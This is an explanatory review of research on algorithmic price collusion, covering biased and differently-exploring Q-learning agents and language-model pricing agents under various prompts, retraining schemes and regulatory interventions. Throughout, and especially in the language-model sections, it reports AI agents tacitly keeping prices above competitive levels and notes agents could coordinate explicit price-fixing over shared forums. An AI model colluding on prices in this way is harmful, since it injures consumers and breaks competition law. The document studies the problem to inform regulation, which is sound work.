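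Therefore, only the comparison within Compte's own experiment isolates the effect of the bias. There, the profit gain rises from 0.18 to 0.66 while everything else stays the same. Constant exploration directly lowers these figures only slightly. Two agents that always preferred a price of 1.9 would still earn about 3.44 each, a profit gain of 0.94, if 10 percent of their prices were chosen at random.

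### Who decides which prices to favour?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the bias only has to favour one action over another, but with seven prices, someone must decide how much to favour each. Compte ranks the prices by the profit a seller would earn if its rival matched them, which builds in a good deal of knowledge about collusion. Making this ranking requires knowing how buyers respond when both prices change together. The monopoly price is at the top by construction, so an agent that starts with this ranking doesn't have to discover which price would be best for both sellers.

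Compte describes the ranking as reflecting the agent's broad understanding of the game, or some natural ordering of its actions. This fairly describes a firm that knows its industry well and can estimate what would happen if all prices rose. It fits less well with the usual worry about Q-learning, that programs with no knowledge of the market learn to charge high prices by themselves.

The result may not depend much on that knowledge, because in this market the ranking is almost the same as a plain preference for higher prices. The only exception is 2.0, which ranks below 1.8 and 1.9. A cruder bonus that simply rose with the price would wrongly favour 2.0, but if both sellers charged 2.0 they would still earn 3.33 each, against 3.53 at the monopoly price. The loss is small because the price list stops at 2.0. If the list ran up to 3.0, the ranking would matter more, although very low profits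 at the highest prices would also pull their Q-values down. Compte tests no other ranking, so it remains a guess that a cruder one would work nearly as well.

Each seller can choose a bias of zero, which removes the ranking's effect, so the ranking doesn't force sellers to collude. But they can't choose a bias toward low prices, which Compte allowed in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma and left out here. Sellers in this experiment therefore can't be tougher than a naive Q-learner.

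A rough calculation suggests that a seller would earn less by being extremely tough. If it always charged 1.4, a rival with a bias of 0.03 would settle at 1.5 and experiment from there. The tough seller would earn about 2.6 per round, compared with 3.01 if it matched the rival's bias. A seller with a mild preference for prices slightly below its rival's could do better, because at 1.6 it earns far more than a rival at 1.8 for as long as the rival stays there. The outcome depends on how quickly the rival's estimates fall, which only a simulation could show.

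### Agents that remember and stop experimenting

I found no test of an action bias on agents like those in the 2020 experiment. Compte notes that his definition of the bias also applies to agents with memory, but he simulates only agents without memory.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025), the nearest work, analyses unbiased Q-learners that remember the previous round's prices and experiment only for a limited time. It covers any number of sellers and any finite list of prices. It gives conditions under which prices above Nash persist and a minimum probability that they emerge. Once experimentation ends, the sellers lock in a fixed set of prices.

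If the same held for biased agents, a small bonus could have a lasting effect by tipping them toward a higher price just before they lock in. But these agents also use their memory to respond to price cuts, and the bonus would affect those responses too. An agent that leans toward high prices after a rival has undercut it would respond less harshly, which could make undercutting profitable and bring prices down. The bonus also has less room to raise profits, since unbiased pairs already reach a profit gain of 0.85. Compte's result is good evidence that a small bias raises prices among memoryless agents that keep experimenting, but we can't assume it would also raise prices among the agents in the 2020 experiment.

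## Agents that lean toward low prices or experiment differently

The biases discussed so far mostly favour high prices. A bias toward low prices might bring prices down, and Compte found that a slight bias toward defection in one agent removes most of the cooperation. But the effect depends on how the designer makes the agent lean toward low prices. The designer can change which price the agent picks, as Compte does and as a prompt against collusion might do for a language model, or change which prices the agent tries out or what it learns from each round.

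### Learning about prices the agent did not charge

An ordinary Q-learning agent updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) tested agents that also update their estimates for other prices. In their market, two sellers offer identical products that cost each seller 2 per unit. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, provided its price is no higher than 10, and sellers with equal prices split them. The agents have no memory and give no weight to future profit. They choose from 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, always charging the one with the highest estimate. The starting estimates are random numbers between 10 and 20, which is optimistic because no price can earn that much.

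The Nash prices on this list are 2.03 and 2.13, and the monopoly price is 10. Over 100 runs with each kind of updating, the final prices were:

| What the agent updates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price, from the exact profit it would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices where its sales show the estimate must be wrong | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

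Suppose both agents charge 8, so each earns 3. Either could take the whole market and earn 5.9 by charging 7.9. But an agent may have tried 7.9 earlier, when its rival charged less, and sold nothing. At the learning rate of 0.1 used here, 16 rounds without a sale bring an estimate down from 15 to below 3. Once the estimates for all other prices are below 3, neither agent tries them again, and both stay at 8. An agent that updates its estimates for every price would calculate in each round that 7.9 would earn more than 8, so it would soon undercut its rival.

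The method in the last row of the table needs much less information. It uses only the fact that a higher price never brings more customers. If an agent charges 5 and sells nothing, it would also have sold nothing at any higher price, so it lowers its estimates for those prices too. The estimates start far too high, so these early corrections push the agents toward low prices while they are still searching.

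However, this rule would not break up a pair that had already settled on 8. Each agent would see that it had sold to half the market and infer that it would sell to at least half at 7.9. That guarantees a profit of only 2.95, less than the 3 it earns at 8. A firm that added the rule to agents already in use might therefore see no change in prices.

The results are similar when the products differ. In a 2022 version of a longer paper, Asker and colleagues report median prices of 8.59 when agents update only the price they charged, 2.53 when they update every price, and 2.89 when they know only that demand slopes downward. In the last case, some runs still ended with prices as high as 9.60.

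Updating every price no longer restores competition once the agents remember the last round's prices and care about future profits. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), agents with a discount factor of 0.95 reached a median price of 6.25 with full updating, 7.50 with the downward-demand rule and 10 with ordinary updating. An agent can calculate what a price cut would have earned immediately, but it can't observe what would have happened next because it never made the cut. If its old estimates for the rounds after a cut are low, cutting looks unprofitable, just as it would if the rival were ready to retaliate.

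Asker and colleagues also paired trained agents with new rivals and switched off their learning. The average price fell from 9.08 to about 4.7 for agents with ordinary updating, and from 3.91 to about 3.1 for those with full updating. So the updating rule matters less after the agents change partners, but still affects prices.

Sellers have little reason to adopt full updating, the more competitive rule. With identical products, both sellers end up charging 2.13 if either uses full updating, so a seller never gains by using it. With differentiated products, Asker and colleagues find that ordinary updating is strictly better for a seller, whatever its rival does. In Compte's experiments, too, the choice that raised a seller's own profit also raised prices. A regulator that wanted sellers to use full updating would probably have to require it.

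### Experiments aimed at low prices

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, cite Asker and colleagues for a finding that high prices break down when agents explore mostly low prices. The 2022 and 2023 versions of Asker and colleagues' *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* contain no such test. The agents in those versions choose every price with equal probability when they experiment, and the closest thing to a bias toward low prices is the downward-demand rule.

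Uniform experiments lower prices, but only when agents run a great many of them. Asker and colleagues let memoryless agents experiment less and less often over 10,000 rounds and then stop. The median final price was 8.03 when the experimentation rate fell to 0.01 percent by the end of those rounds, 6.27 when it fell to 10 percent, and 4.15 when it fell to 40 percent.

Experimenting with a low price can bring prices down by teaching the agent that undercutting earns more, or by taking the rival's customers and so lowering the rival's estimate of what its high price earns. Suppose both agents charge 8.34 and earn 3.17 each. An agent that repeatedly tried any price between about 5.2 and 8.3 would learn that it earns more by undercutting. If it tried 3 instead, it would earn only 1 and learn that low prices earn less, although its rival would still lose a round of sales.

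By this arithmetic, an agent learns most from experiments just below its rival's price, not near cost. Uniform experiments already undercut a rival at 8.34 about five times in six, so favoring low prices would change little at first. It would matter more once prices fell to 3 or 4, because most uniform experiments would then be above the rival's price.

Real firms often run A/B tests, in which they charge two prices and compare sales. Asker and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a demand model built from such tests as one sign of a competitive algorithm, as long as the tests are too small to affect rivals. *Experimentation, Biased Learning, and Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) studies sellers that run A/B tests and fit a straight-line demand curve to their own data, without seeing their rivals' prices. Under certain conditions on demand,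 these sellers converge to a "conjectural variations" equilibrium, in which each one prices as if its rivals would respond to its price changes in a fixed way. The equilibrium price can differ from the Nash price, so A/B testing alone is weak evidence that an algorithm is competitive.

### Owners who choose how much to experiment

In most of these experiments, the researcher sets the exploration rate. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), the agents' owners choose it. Each of two owners picks a constant exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and then collects its long-run average profit. The analysis covers games whose actions can be ranked from least to most cooperative, including the prisoner's dilemma and price competition between differentiated products.

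If one agent never explores and the other does, both end up competing. The update rule suggests that this happens because an agent that never explores leaves an action only when that action does badly. While this agent cooperates, its rival sometimes undercuts it, and eventually a long run of undercutting pushes the agent's estimate for cooperating below the Nash profit. It then defects, and it never tries cooperation again because defecting never earns less than the Nash profit. Its rival learns to defect too, but still cooperates now and then when it experiments.

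These accidents benefit the agent that doesn't explore. In Compte's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1, a rival with an exploration rate of 0.1 would cooperate by chance in 5 percent of rounds. The agent that never explores would earn 1.075 on average and its rival 0.925.

An owner whose rival explores can always earn more than the Nash profit by switching off its own agent's exploration, so it would not accept a pair of settings that gave it less. If neither agent explores, some cooperation can survive, and Conjeaud shows that both owners again earn more than the Nash profit. Collusion therefore returns when both owners choose their settings well, in the sense that in every equilibrium both earn more than they would under competition.

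The guaranteed gain may be very small, however. In the example above, it is 7.5 percent when the rival's exploration rate is 0.1 and less than 1 percent when the rate is 0.01. The proof also doesn't show that every such game has an equilibrium. Conjeaud finds equilibria by simulation in a prisoner's dilemma and a pricing duopoly, where owners tend to choose more exploration than is good for their joint profit. An agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting is profitable, and can exploit a slower rival that is still cooperating. Because both owners have this incentive, cooperation falls but doesn't disappear.

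Banchio and Mantegazza showed that two agents with the same exploration rate cooperate only if that rate is low enough. According to Conjeaud, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found a similar limit in simulations. So too little exploration can keep prices high, because the agents rarely discover that undercutting is profitable. But agents that start out competing need some exploration to begin cooperating, as Compte's agents did.

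Carissimo and colleagues let owners choose more settings and got prices closer to the competitive level. Each owner picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each, and each agent can see its rival's last price. The researchers simulated all one million pairs of settings, running each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds. They found a single equilibrium, where prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The settings that produced very high prices were not best responses to each other, so the researchers argue that someone would have to coordinate the choice of those settings.

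The two results are compatible, since prices slightly above the competitive level still give both owners more than the Nash profit. But they suggest that collusion shrinks when owners can adjust more of the algorithm. In Compte's experiments, owners choose the bias while exploration and learning rates stay fixed. If owners could also adjust those rates, they might give up some of the cooperation the bias creates, as Conjeaud's owners do. None of the three studies tests this combination.

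### What lasts if agents keep experimenting

*On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves the result mentioned earlier, that only strict Nash equilibria persist when experiments are very rare. The proof compares how easily agents leave each resting point, meaning a state they would stay in forever if they never experimented. For two memoryless agents, any shared price can be a resting point. But from any shared price above the lowest, a single experiment by one agent can start a move to another resting point that ranks lower in the paper's ordering. Leaving the competitive outcome takes more than one agent's experiment, so the agents eventually reach it and almost always stay there.

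The proof covers games in which the seller with the higher price gets the lowest possible payoff, as happens when products are identical. In Calvano and colleagues' market, and in Compte's version of it, the more expensive seller keeps some customers, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

In simulations with a small constant exploration rate, Xu and Zhao found that agents learned the competitive price when the discount factor was below 0.75. Most other experiments use 0.95. Xu and Zhao think a high discount factor inflates an agent's estimates of what each price will earn, because every update includes the agent's highest Q-value. An agent that undercuts its rival may win the whole market and still earn less than it estimated, so it abandons the lower price. Both agents then jump to higher prices, and if they land on the same one as exploration fades, they can get stuck there. The high starting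 estimates in Asker and colleagues' experiment have a similar effect, even though those agents ignore the future.

Xu and Zhao therefore make the odd recommendation of setting a minimum price. This could prevent much higher prices, because a seller that cut its price to the minimum would still earn enough to keep it there.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion for a different kind of agent. Their agents don't keep Q-values. Each one holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and usually plays a near-best response to it. After a long block of rounds, it may test the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. Even if the belief passes, the agent sometimes replaces it anyway, with probability

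ξ^f(V)

where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted profit the agent expects, and f is a function that increases with V. If ξ is 0.01, an agent with f(V) = 1 replaces a belief that has passed in 1 percent of cases, while an agent with f(V) = 2 does so in only 0.01 percent. The seller that is doing worst is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement. In the long run, if all sellers use the same f, the arrangements that last are those in which the worst-off seller does as well as possible.

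Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose how much to produce and remember recent public signals, such as market prices. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and get accurate enough signals, with suitable learning settings every long-run outcome gives each firm more than the competitive profit. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

Both papers find that only equilibria, or something close to them, last, but the available equilibria differ. In Xu and Zhao's games, memoryless agents have only one strict equilibrium, and it is competitive. Wang and Wu's firms can respond to past signals, which makes collusion an equilibrium too. The outcome then depends on how firms explore. Xu and Zhao's agents explore at the same rate however much they earn, while Wang and Wu's firms explore less when they expect high profits, so profitable arrangements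 are harder to upset. Without memory, Wang and Wu's firms would have no collusive equilibrium to preserve by exploring less.

Exploring less when profits are high is a plausible bias, since a firm is more likely to leave its pricing software alone when it is doing well. A firm that explores more readily than its rivals at the same profit can steer the group toward equilibria where it earns more. The owners in Conjeaud's study similarly gain from extra exploration, but there it reduces joint profit.

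Both theories describe the limit in which unnecessary experiments become extremely rare. They don't specify how long it takes to reach that limit, so they don't predict what a firm would see in its first few years.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

A firm might tell its pricing agent to be conservative without saying what it should be careful about. An agent that is careful not to start a price war will hesitate to undercut and may overlook an occasional cut by its rival. This resembles Compte's bias toward cooperation and tends to keep prices up. If the agent is instead careful not to earn less than its rival, it will undercut more readily and respond to its rival's cuts, because it risks earning less whenever it charges more.

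*Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay* (Han, 2025) tests agents with different attitudes to earning less than their rivals, in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents store past rounds and learn by revisiting some of them, a method called experience replay. Each agent counts how often rivals have earned more than it did after each of its actions. It revisits a stored round with probability proportional to exp(λp), where p is either this count or the round's rank by this count.

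When λ is positive, the agent learns mostly from rounds whose actions left it behind, which Han calls tolerance of underperformance. When λ is negative, it learns mostly from rounds whose actions kept it level or ahead, which Han calls aversion. If p is the rank, the agent is about seven times as likely to draw a round ranked two places higher when λ is 1, and about one-seventh as likely when λ is −1.

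Agents averse to underperformance converged to the Nash price, while tolerant ones tended to charge more. The tolerant agents also kept prices above the Nash level when Han paired them with rivals from separate training runs, unlike the agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Han argues that agents can learn to collude only if they tolerate some undercutting while they learn.

A simpler possible explanation is that the result comes from which prices the agents keep learning about, whatever attitude the setting represents. With Calvano and colleagues' demand numbers, the seller with the higher price earns less than its rival at every pair of prices on their list. A tolerant agent may therefore learn mostly about prices that are high relative to its rival's, and an averse agent mostly about prices that are relatively low. Under either explanation, the bias affects prices without changing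 the profits or adding a bonus to any action.

Tolerance did not guarantee high prices, which were harder to reach with more sellers and also depended on the type of algorithm. When Han replaced the tables of Q-values with neural networks, agents that sampled stored rounds uniformly converged to the Nash price.

Aversion to falling behind can have a different effect if it enters through the reward. Han reports that an earlier method, inequity aversion, which builds differences in reward into the agent's objective, led to prices above the Nash level. Compte's payoffs suggest one reason. Suppose an agent subtracts from its reward half of any amount by which its rival out-earns it. Cooperating with a defector then gives it a reward of −2 instead of −0.5, and the Q-value of cooperating settles 0.15 below that of defecting, instead of 0.075. Against a steady cooperator, the difference remains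 0.025. An agent with a bias of 0.1 toward cooperation would keep cooperating with a steady defector without the penalty, but would stop with it. The penalty would also make it harder for two agents to escape mutual defection, because each failed attempt at cooperation would lower the agent's reward more.

Han cites a finding that about 43 percent of companies in the S&P 500 base some incentives on performance relative to other firms. A manager paid this way might reject a moderate bias toward cooperation even if it raised the firm's profit, because the first seller to adopt such a bias helps its rival more than itself.

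## Language-model sellers: biases from training and from prompts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can set prices without any practice in the market. A firm describes the task in a written prompt, adds recent prices and sales, and asks for the next price. The model may tend to choose some prices over others even before it receives any sales data, because of how its developer trained it or how the firm worded the prompt.

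*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tests models from several developers in a pricing game with more than two sellers. It finds that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. OpenAI's GPT was the most inclined to raise prices, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was the least. Such differences most likely come from training.

### How a trained lean becomes a bonus

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting from an earlier version of itself, called the reference policy. A policy here is just a probability for each action. Suppose there are two prices, the reference policy picks the high one with probability r, and the trained model picks it with probability x. Training then maximises

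x·Q(high) + (1 − x)·Q(low) − τ·[x·log(x/r) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − r))]

The first two terms are the average value of the model's choices. The square brackets measure how far the model has moved from the reference policy, and τ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

log(x/(1 − x)) = log(r/(1 − r)) + [Q(high) − Q(low)]/τ

With any number of prices, the same steps make the probability of action a proportional to reference(a)·exp(Q(a)/τ). This equals exp([Q(a) + τ·log reference(a)]/τ), so the model chooses as if τ·log reference(a) were added to each Q-value. Compte's bias works the same way, changing the choice but not the profit estimates.

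For example, if the reference policy picks the high price 60 percent of the time and τ is 0.1, the high price gets a bonus of 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04, relative to the low one. In Compte's main example, a bias of that size was an equilibrium.

But the two agents would behave quite differently. Compte's agent takes the top-rated action unless it is experimenting, whereas the formula gives only a probability for each action. In his prisoner's dilemma, the Q-value of defecting exceeds that of cooperating by 0.025 against a steady cooperator and by 0.075 against a steady defector. With those Q-values, the trained model would cooperate with the cooperator 54 percent of the time and with the defector 41 percent of the time, compared with 95 and 5 percent for Compte's agent. To respond nearly as sharply with the same bonus, the model would need a much weaker penalty and a reference policy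 that leans much more strongly toward cooperation. For example, with τ at 0.01 and a reference policy that cooperates 98 percent of the time, it would cooperate with the cooperator 80 percent of the time and with the defector 3 percent of the time.

The effect of a bonus also depends on the units of the training reward. If training rewarded the profit of a single round, defecting would earn 0.5 more than cooperating against either rival, so a bonus of 0.04 would make almost no difference.

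The analogy is even looser for a model that a firm only prompts. Such a model has no table of Q-values to update after each new profit, and it doesn't experiment at a fixed rate. How often it tries a new price depends on its instructions and on the randomness in its text generation. It has also learned a good deal about pricing from its training, so it may avoid a price cut that it has never tried. No single number describes its bias, which can change with the wording of the prompt or the recent history of prices. The formula explains how a bias can survive training, but experiments are needed to find the effect on prices.

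### Two prompts and the fear of a price war

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents, which had done best in a test with a single seller, into Calvano and colleagues' duopoly. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw its unit cost and a history of up to 100 past rounds, which listed both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent wrote down plans and insights for its next round. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

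Fish and colleagues told every agent in its prompt that its top priority was the user's long-run profit, and no prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation. They varied only the next sentence or two. In one version, here called the profit prompt, they told the agent to explore many strategies but not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, the undercutting prompt, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor.

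Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged prices over the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.93, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the profit prompt consistently said yes when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, so the extra information in the undercutting prompt doesn't explain the difference.

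GPT-4 is several generations old, but the results also held with GPT-5.2. Prices were high after 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one price change an hour. Den Boer and colleagues' objection that Q-learning takes too long to learn therefore doesn't apply to these models.

The undercutting prompt doesn't always lead to high prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, which differs by a sentence or two, the average price was below Nash and only 29 percent of runs ended above it.

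To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

To test whether the agent's written plans affect its prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted the agent's other notes and let it choose a price again. They did this 3,024 times, using three different sentences. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9 percent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, which suggests that agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars even when their plans didn't mention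 them.

Deleting the notes could have changed the price, but Fish and colleagues deleted them in the same way in another test, where they inserted sentences about undercutting and prices fell by 0.038. The 0.077 difference between the two tests must therefore come from the inserted sentences. This is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices. It is weaker evidence of how much of the final price this concern explains, because the tests covered only rounds 2 to 13 and measured a single choice each time.

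### Whether rivals actually retaliate

Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price depends on its own and its rival's prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, an agent charged 0.103 more for each unit increase in its rival's last price and 0.484 more for each unit increase in its own. With the undercutting prompt, the figures were 0.022 and 0.280. The researchers interpret the positive response to the rival's price as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and the response to the agent's own price as a sign that rewards and punishments last for several rounds.

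The estimated punishment is very mild, though. If a rival permanently lowers its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt eventually lowers its own by only 0.103 × 0.10 / (1 − 0.484), or about 0.02. If both sellers charge 1.925 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.60, the other would settle at about 1.86 by this estimate. The seller that cut its price would then earn 0.386 per round, up from 0.3375, so retaliation of this size would not deter it.

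Garra's agents responded much more strongly in the long run. With the profit prompt, the coefficients were 0.077 for the rival's price and 0.919 for the agent's own. An agent would therefore eventually match about 95 percent of a rival's lasting price cut, though it would take about eight rounds to make half of that adjustment. A seller that made the same cut to 1.60 would earn only about 0.28 once its rival had caught up. The immediate response was stronger with the undercutting prompt, at 0.165, the opposite of what Fish and colleagues found. A stronger immediate response to the rival therefore can't explain the higher prices with the profit prompt in every model.

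These calculations extrapolate from everyday price movements, and agents might respond differently to a large cut. Still, the GPT-4 agents seem to have avoided price cuts partly because they predicted retaliation that their rivals would hardly have carried out. If so, their behaviour is closer to an action bias than to a reward-punishment scheme. A naive Q-learner would eventually try undercutting and learn how profitable it is, whereas a language model may never test its prediction.

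Researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents, so Fish and colleagues can't say what in the training makes the model avoid price wars. They suggest this tendency could grow as developers train new models on more texts about antitrust cases, including studies of algorithmic collusion.

### One model behind both sellers

In these experiments, each agent's bias affects its own price, and the agents influence each other only through the market. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies what could happen if both sellers get their prices from the same model and the developer later retrains it on the results. The analysis is theoretical, and sellers can charge only a high price or a low one. In the main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns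 1.5.

Two numbers describe the model. Its propensity θ is the probability that it is in a "high-price mode" in a given round. Both sellers face the same mode. Its output fidelity ρ is the probability that each seller's recommendation matches that mode. At a fidelity of 1, both sellers always receive the same recommendation, while at 0.5 their recommendations are unrelated. A seller that sometimes ignores the model's advice has the same effect as lower fidelity.

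Retraining moves the model toward whichever recommendation, high or low, earns more profit on average. With θ at 0.5 and fidelity ρ at 0.85, when one seller gets a high recommendation, the other also gets one 74.5 percent of the time. High recommendations then earn 2.62 on average and low ones 2.38, so retraining moves the model toward high prices. If ρ is 0.7 instead, the sellers' prices differ more often. High recommendations then earn 2.37 and low ones 2.63, so retraining moves the model toward low prices.

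A seller that changed only its own price would earn 0.5 more with the low price than with the high one, whatever its rival charged. The comparison doesn't show this, because when one seller gets a high recommendation, the other usually does too.

Cao and Hu calculate that high prices can last only if fidelity is above about 0.789 in this example. Retraining always ends in low prices below that level, while above it the outcome depends on the initial value of θ, the model's lean toward recommending high prices. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.154 ends up recommending low prices. One that starts higher settles at a θ of 0.846, and both sellers then charge the high price in about 61 percent of rounds. But at a fidelity of exactly 1, the model ends up recommending only high prices from any starting point between 0 and 1.

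These results assume that the developer retrains on so much data that chance plays no role. With less data, a run of bad luck can push a model that started with a high enough θ into low prices. Starting from a θ of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.85, Cao and Hu simulated 20 histories for each amount of data:

| Rounds of data per retraining | Histories that ended in high prices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 70% |
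| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 100% |

Cao and Hu therefore warn about two practices. Firms often remove randomness from a model's output to make its prices consistent, which raises fidelity. Developers also retrain large models infrequently because retraining is expensive, so each retraining uses more data.

The retraining rule resembles the formula for a trained lean. Each retraining adds a multiple of the measured profit advantage to log(θ/(1 − θ)), so the initial lean enters the rule in the same way that the reference policy enters the formula. But the additions accumulate while the initial lean stays the same size. The lean therefore works more like an optimistic starting value than a permanent bonus, and in the long run it matters only because it helps determine whether prices end up high or low.

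The argument depends mainly on the assumption that both sellers share one mode in each round. If the model drew a separate mode for each seller, their recommendations would be unrelated, low prices would always earn more, and retraining would always lower prices. Two firms that send the model the same market news might well receive similar advice, but firms that send different sales histories might not. Cao and Hu leave the case of different histories to later work.

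Retraining would also be slow. The simulations run for 1,000 retrainings, which would take at least 500 years at the 6 to 12 months that Cao and Hu give as the usual gap between major model releases. The developer would also need to collect and train on data about the sellers' prices and profits, or about whether they kept following its advice. For the foreseeable future, a model's existing bias probably matters more than how retraining changes it.

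Cao and Hu think that current language models already tend toward high prices. They cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated about 98 percent of the time when the prompt presented a game as a real business situation, but only 37 percent when it presented the same rules as an imaginary world. The result supports their view, but it also shows how much this tendency depends on the prompt, an effect their own model leaves out.

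### Telling the agents not to collude

Prompts might be able to lower prices as well as raise them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) told agents to avoid collusion but didn't explain how. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in a market with the same Nash price as in Fish and colleagues' experiment. They ran each condition five times. They instructed patient agents, but not short-sighted ones, to care about future profits.

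| Sellers | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One of each | 2.00 | 1.05 |

The instruction brought the patient agents' price down to just above the unit cost of 1, about 29 percent below the Nash price. A self-interested agent would charge more, because a higher price would earn it more even if its rival stayed near cost. Under the demand formula, two sellers that both charge 1.04 would each earn about 0.02 per round, roughly a tenth of the Nash profit.

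But the model also misjudged prices without the instruction. The patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Each seller earns only about 0.24 at that price, a profit gain of about 0.14, so they benefited little from charging so much. The short-sighted agents charged close to cost even without the instruction. GPT-5-mini seems to price either far too high or close to cost in this game, and the instruction may simply have switched the patient agents from the first to the second. A model that judged competitive prices more accurately might respond to the instruction by moving to the Nash price.

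Keppo and colleagues point out that a firm would have little reason to add such an instruction, and regulators would struggle to check that it had. Their study doesn't cover the case where only one seller has the instruction. When one of Compte's agents had a slight bias toward defection, both agents did worse, so giving the instruction to one seller could hurt the other too.

Asking a model whether it would collude is no substitute for such an instruction. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, yet agents from the same model family had kept prices high in their experiment.

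### Warnings, damages and a new seller

Garra tested three less direct interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each combination of intervention and prompt. One was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that persistently high prices might lead to penalties. Another left the prompt alone and subtracted expected damages from the profits the agents saw. The last added a third seller that drew its price at random from between 1.43 and 1.52. These are the average prices over the last 50 rounds:

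| Intervention | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed a little more than half of the price increase above the Nash price, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price. The warning had a much weaker effect than Keppo and colleagues' instruction, perhaps because it mentioned a risk of penalties instead of telling the agents what to do. But the two studies used different models, so the wording may not be the reason.

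Under the undercutting prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning, but with only seven runs this could easily be chance. Garra's main statistical tests compare the two prompts under each intervention, not each intervention with the baseline. They show no significant difference between the prompts once the warning is in place, but a test this small could miss a real difference.

The damages grow the further prices rise above the Nash price and the longer they stay there. A seller's overcharge is the amount by which its price exceeds the Nash price, times the units it sold. Each round, the regulator's formula adds 15 percent of this overcharge to a running total that shrinks by a tenth per round. It then multiplies the total by a probability of detection, which rises when average prices have been high over the last 25 rounds or have just increased. The agents see only their reduced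 profits, not the formula.

In this experiment quantities are a hundred times larger than in the original demand formula, so two sellers at the monopoly price each earn 33.8 per round. If they stay there, expected damages of about 16.3 leave each with 17.4, less than the 22.3 they would earn at the Nash price. But moderate collusion is still profitable, since if both held a price of about 1.65, each would keep roughly 26.9 after damages. Garra's agents ended up well below that price, so the intervention worked better than one would expect from the sellers' incentives alone. Agents that were better at finding profitable prices might settle higher.

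The third seller had the largest effect, and no run ended above the Nash price. Some of this is ordinary competition, because a third product lowers the Nash price from 1.473 to 1.389. With the profit prompt, however, the price fell from 1.730 to 1.325, and the lower Nash price accounts for only about a fifth of that fall. The rest may have come from disrupting the two agents' coordination, or from the agents competing harder than their own interest required. A regulator couldn't easily copy this intervention, since it would need a real seller with real products.

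Garra also reports that the agents' plans mentioned price wars much less often with the warning, in 503 sentences compared with 1,610 at baseline. However, the baseline count appears to come from 42 runs and the count with the warning from 14. If so, the plans mentioned price wars in about 38 sentences per run at baseline and 36 with the warning, which is hardly a change.

### When sellers can talk

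The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment could not exchange messages, so any collusion between them was tacit. Many deployed agents can communicate with each other. Anthropic, for instance, gave 45 agents a shared forum to coordinate a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents selling competing products could use such a forum to agree on prices, which would be explicit price-fixing.

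*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tests this difference in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. Language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

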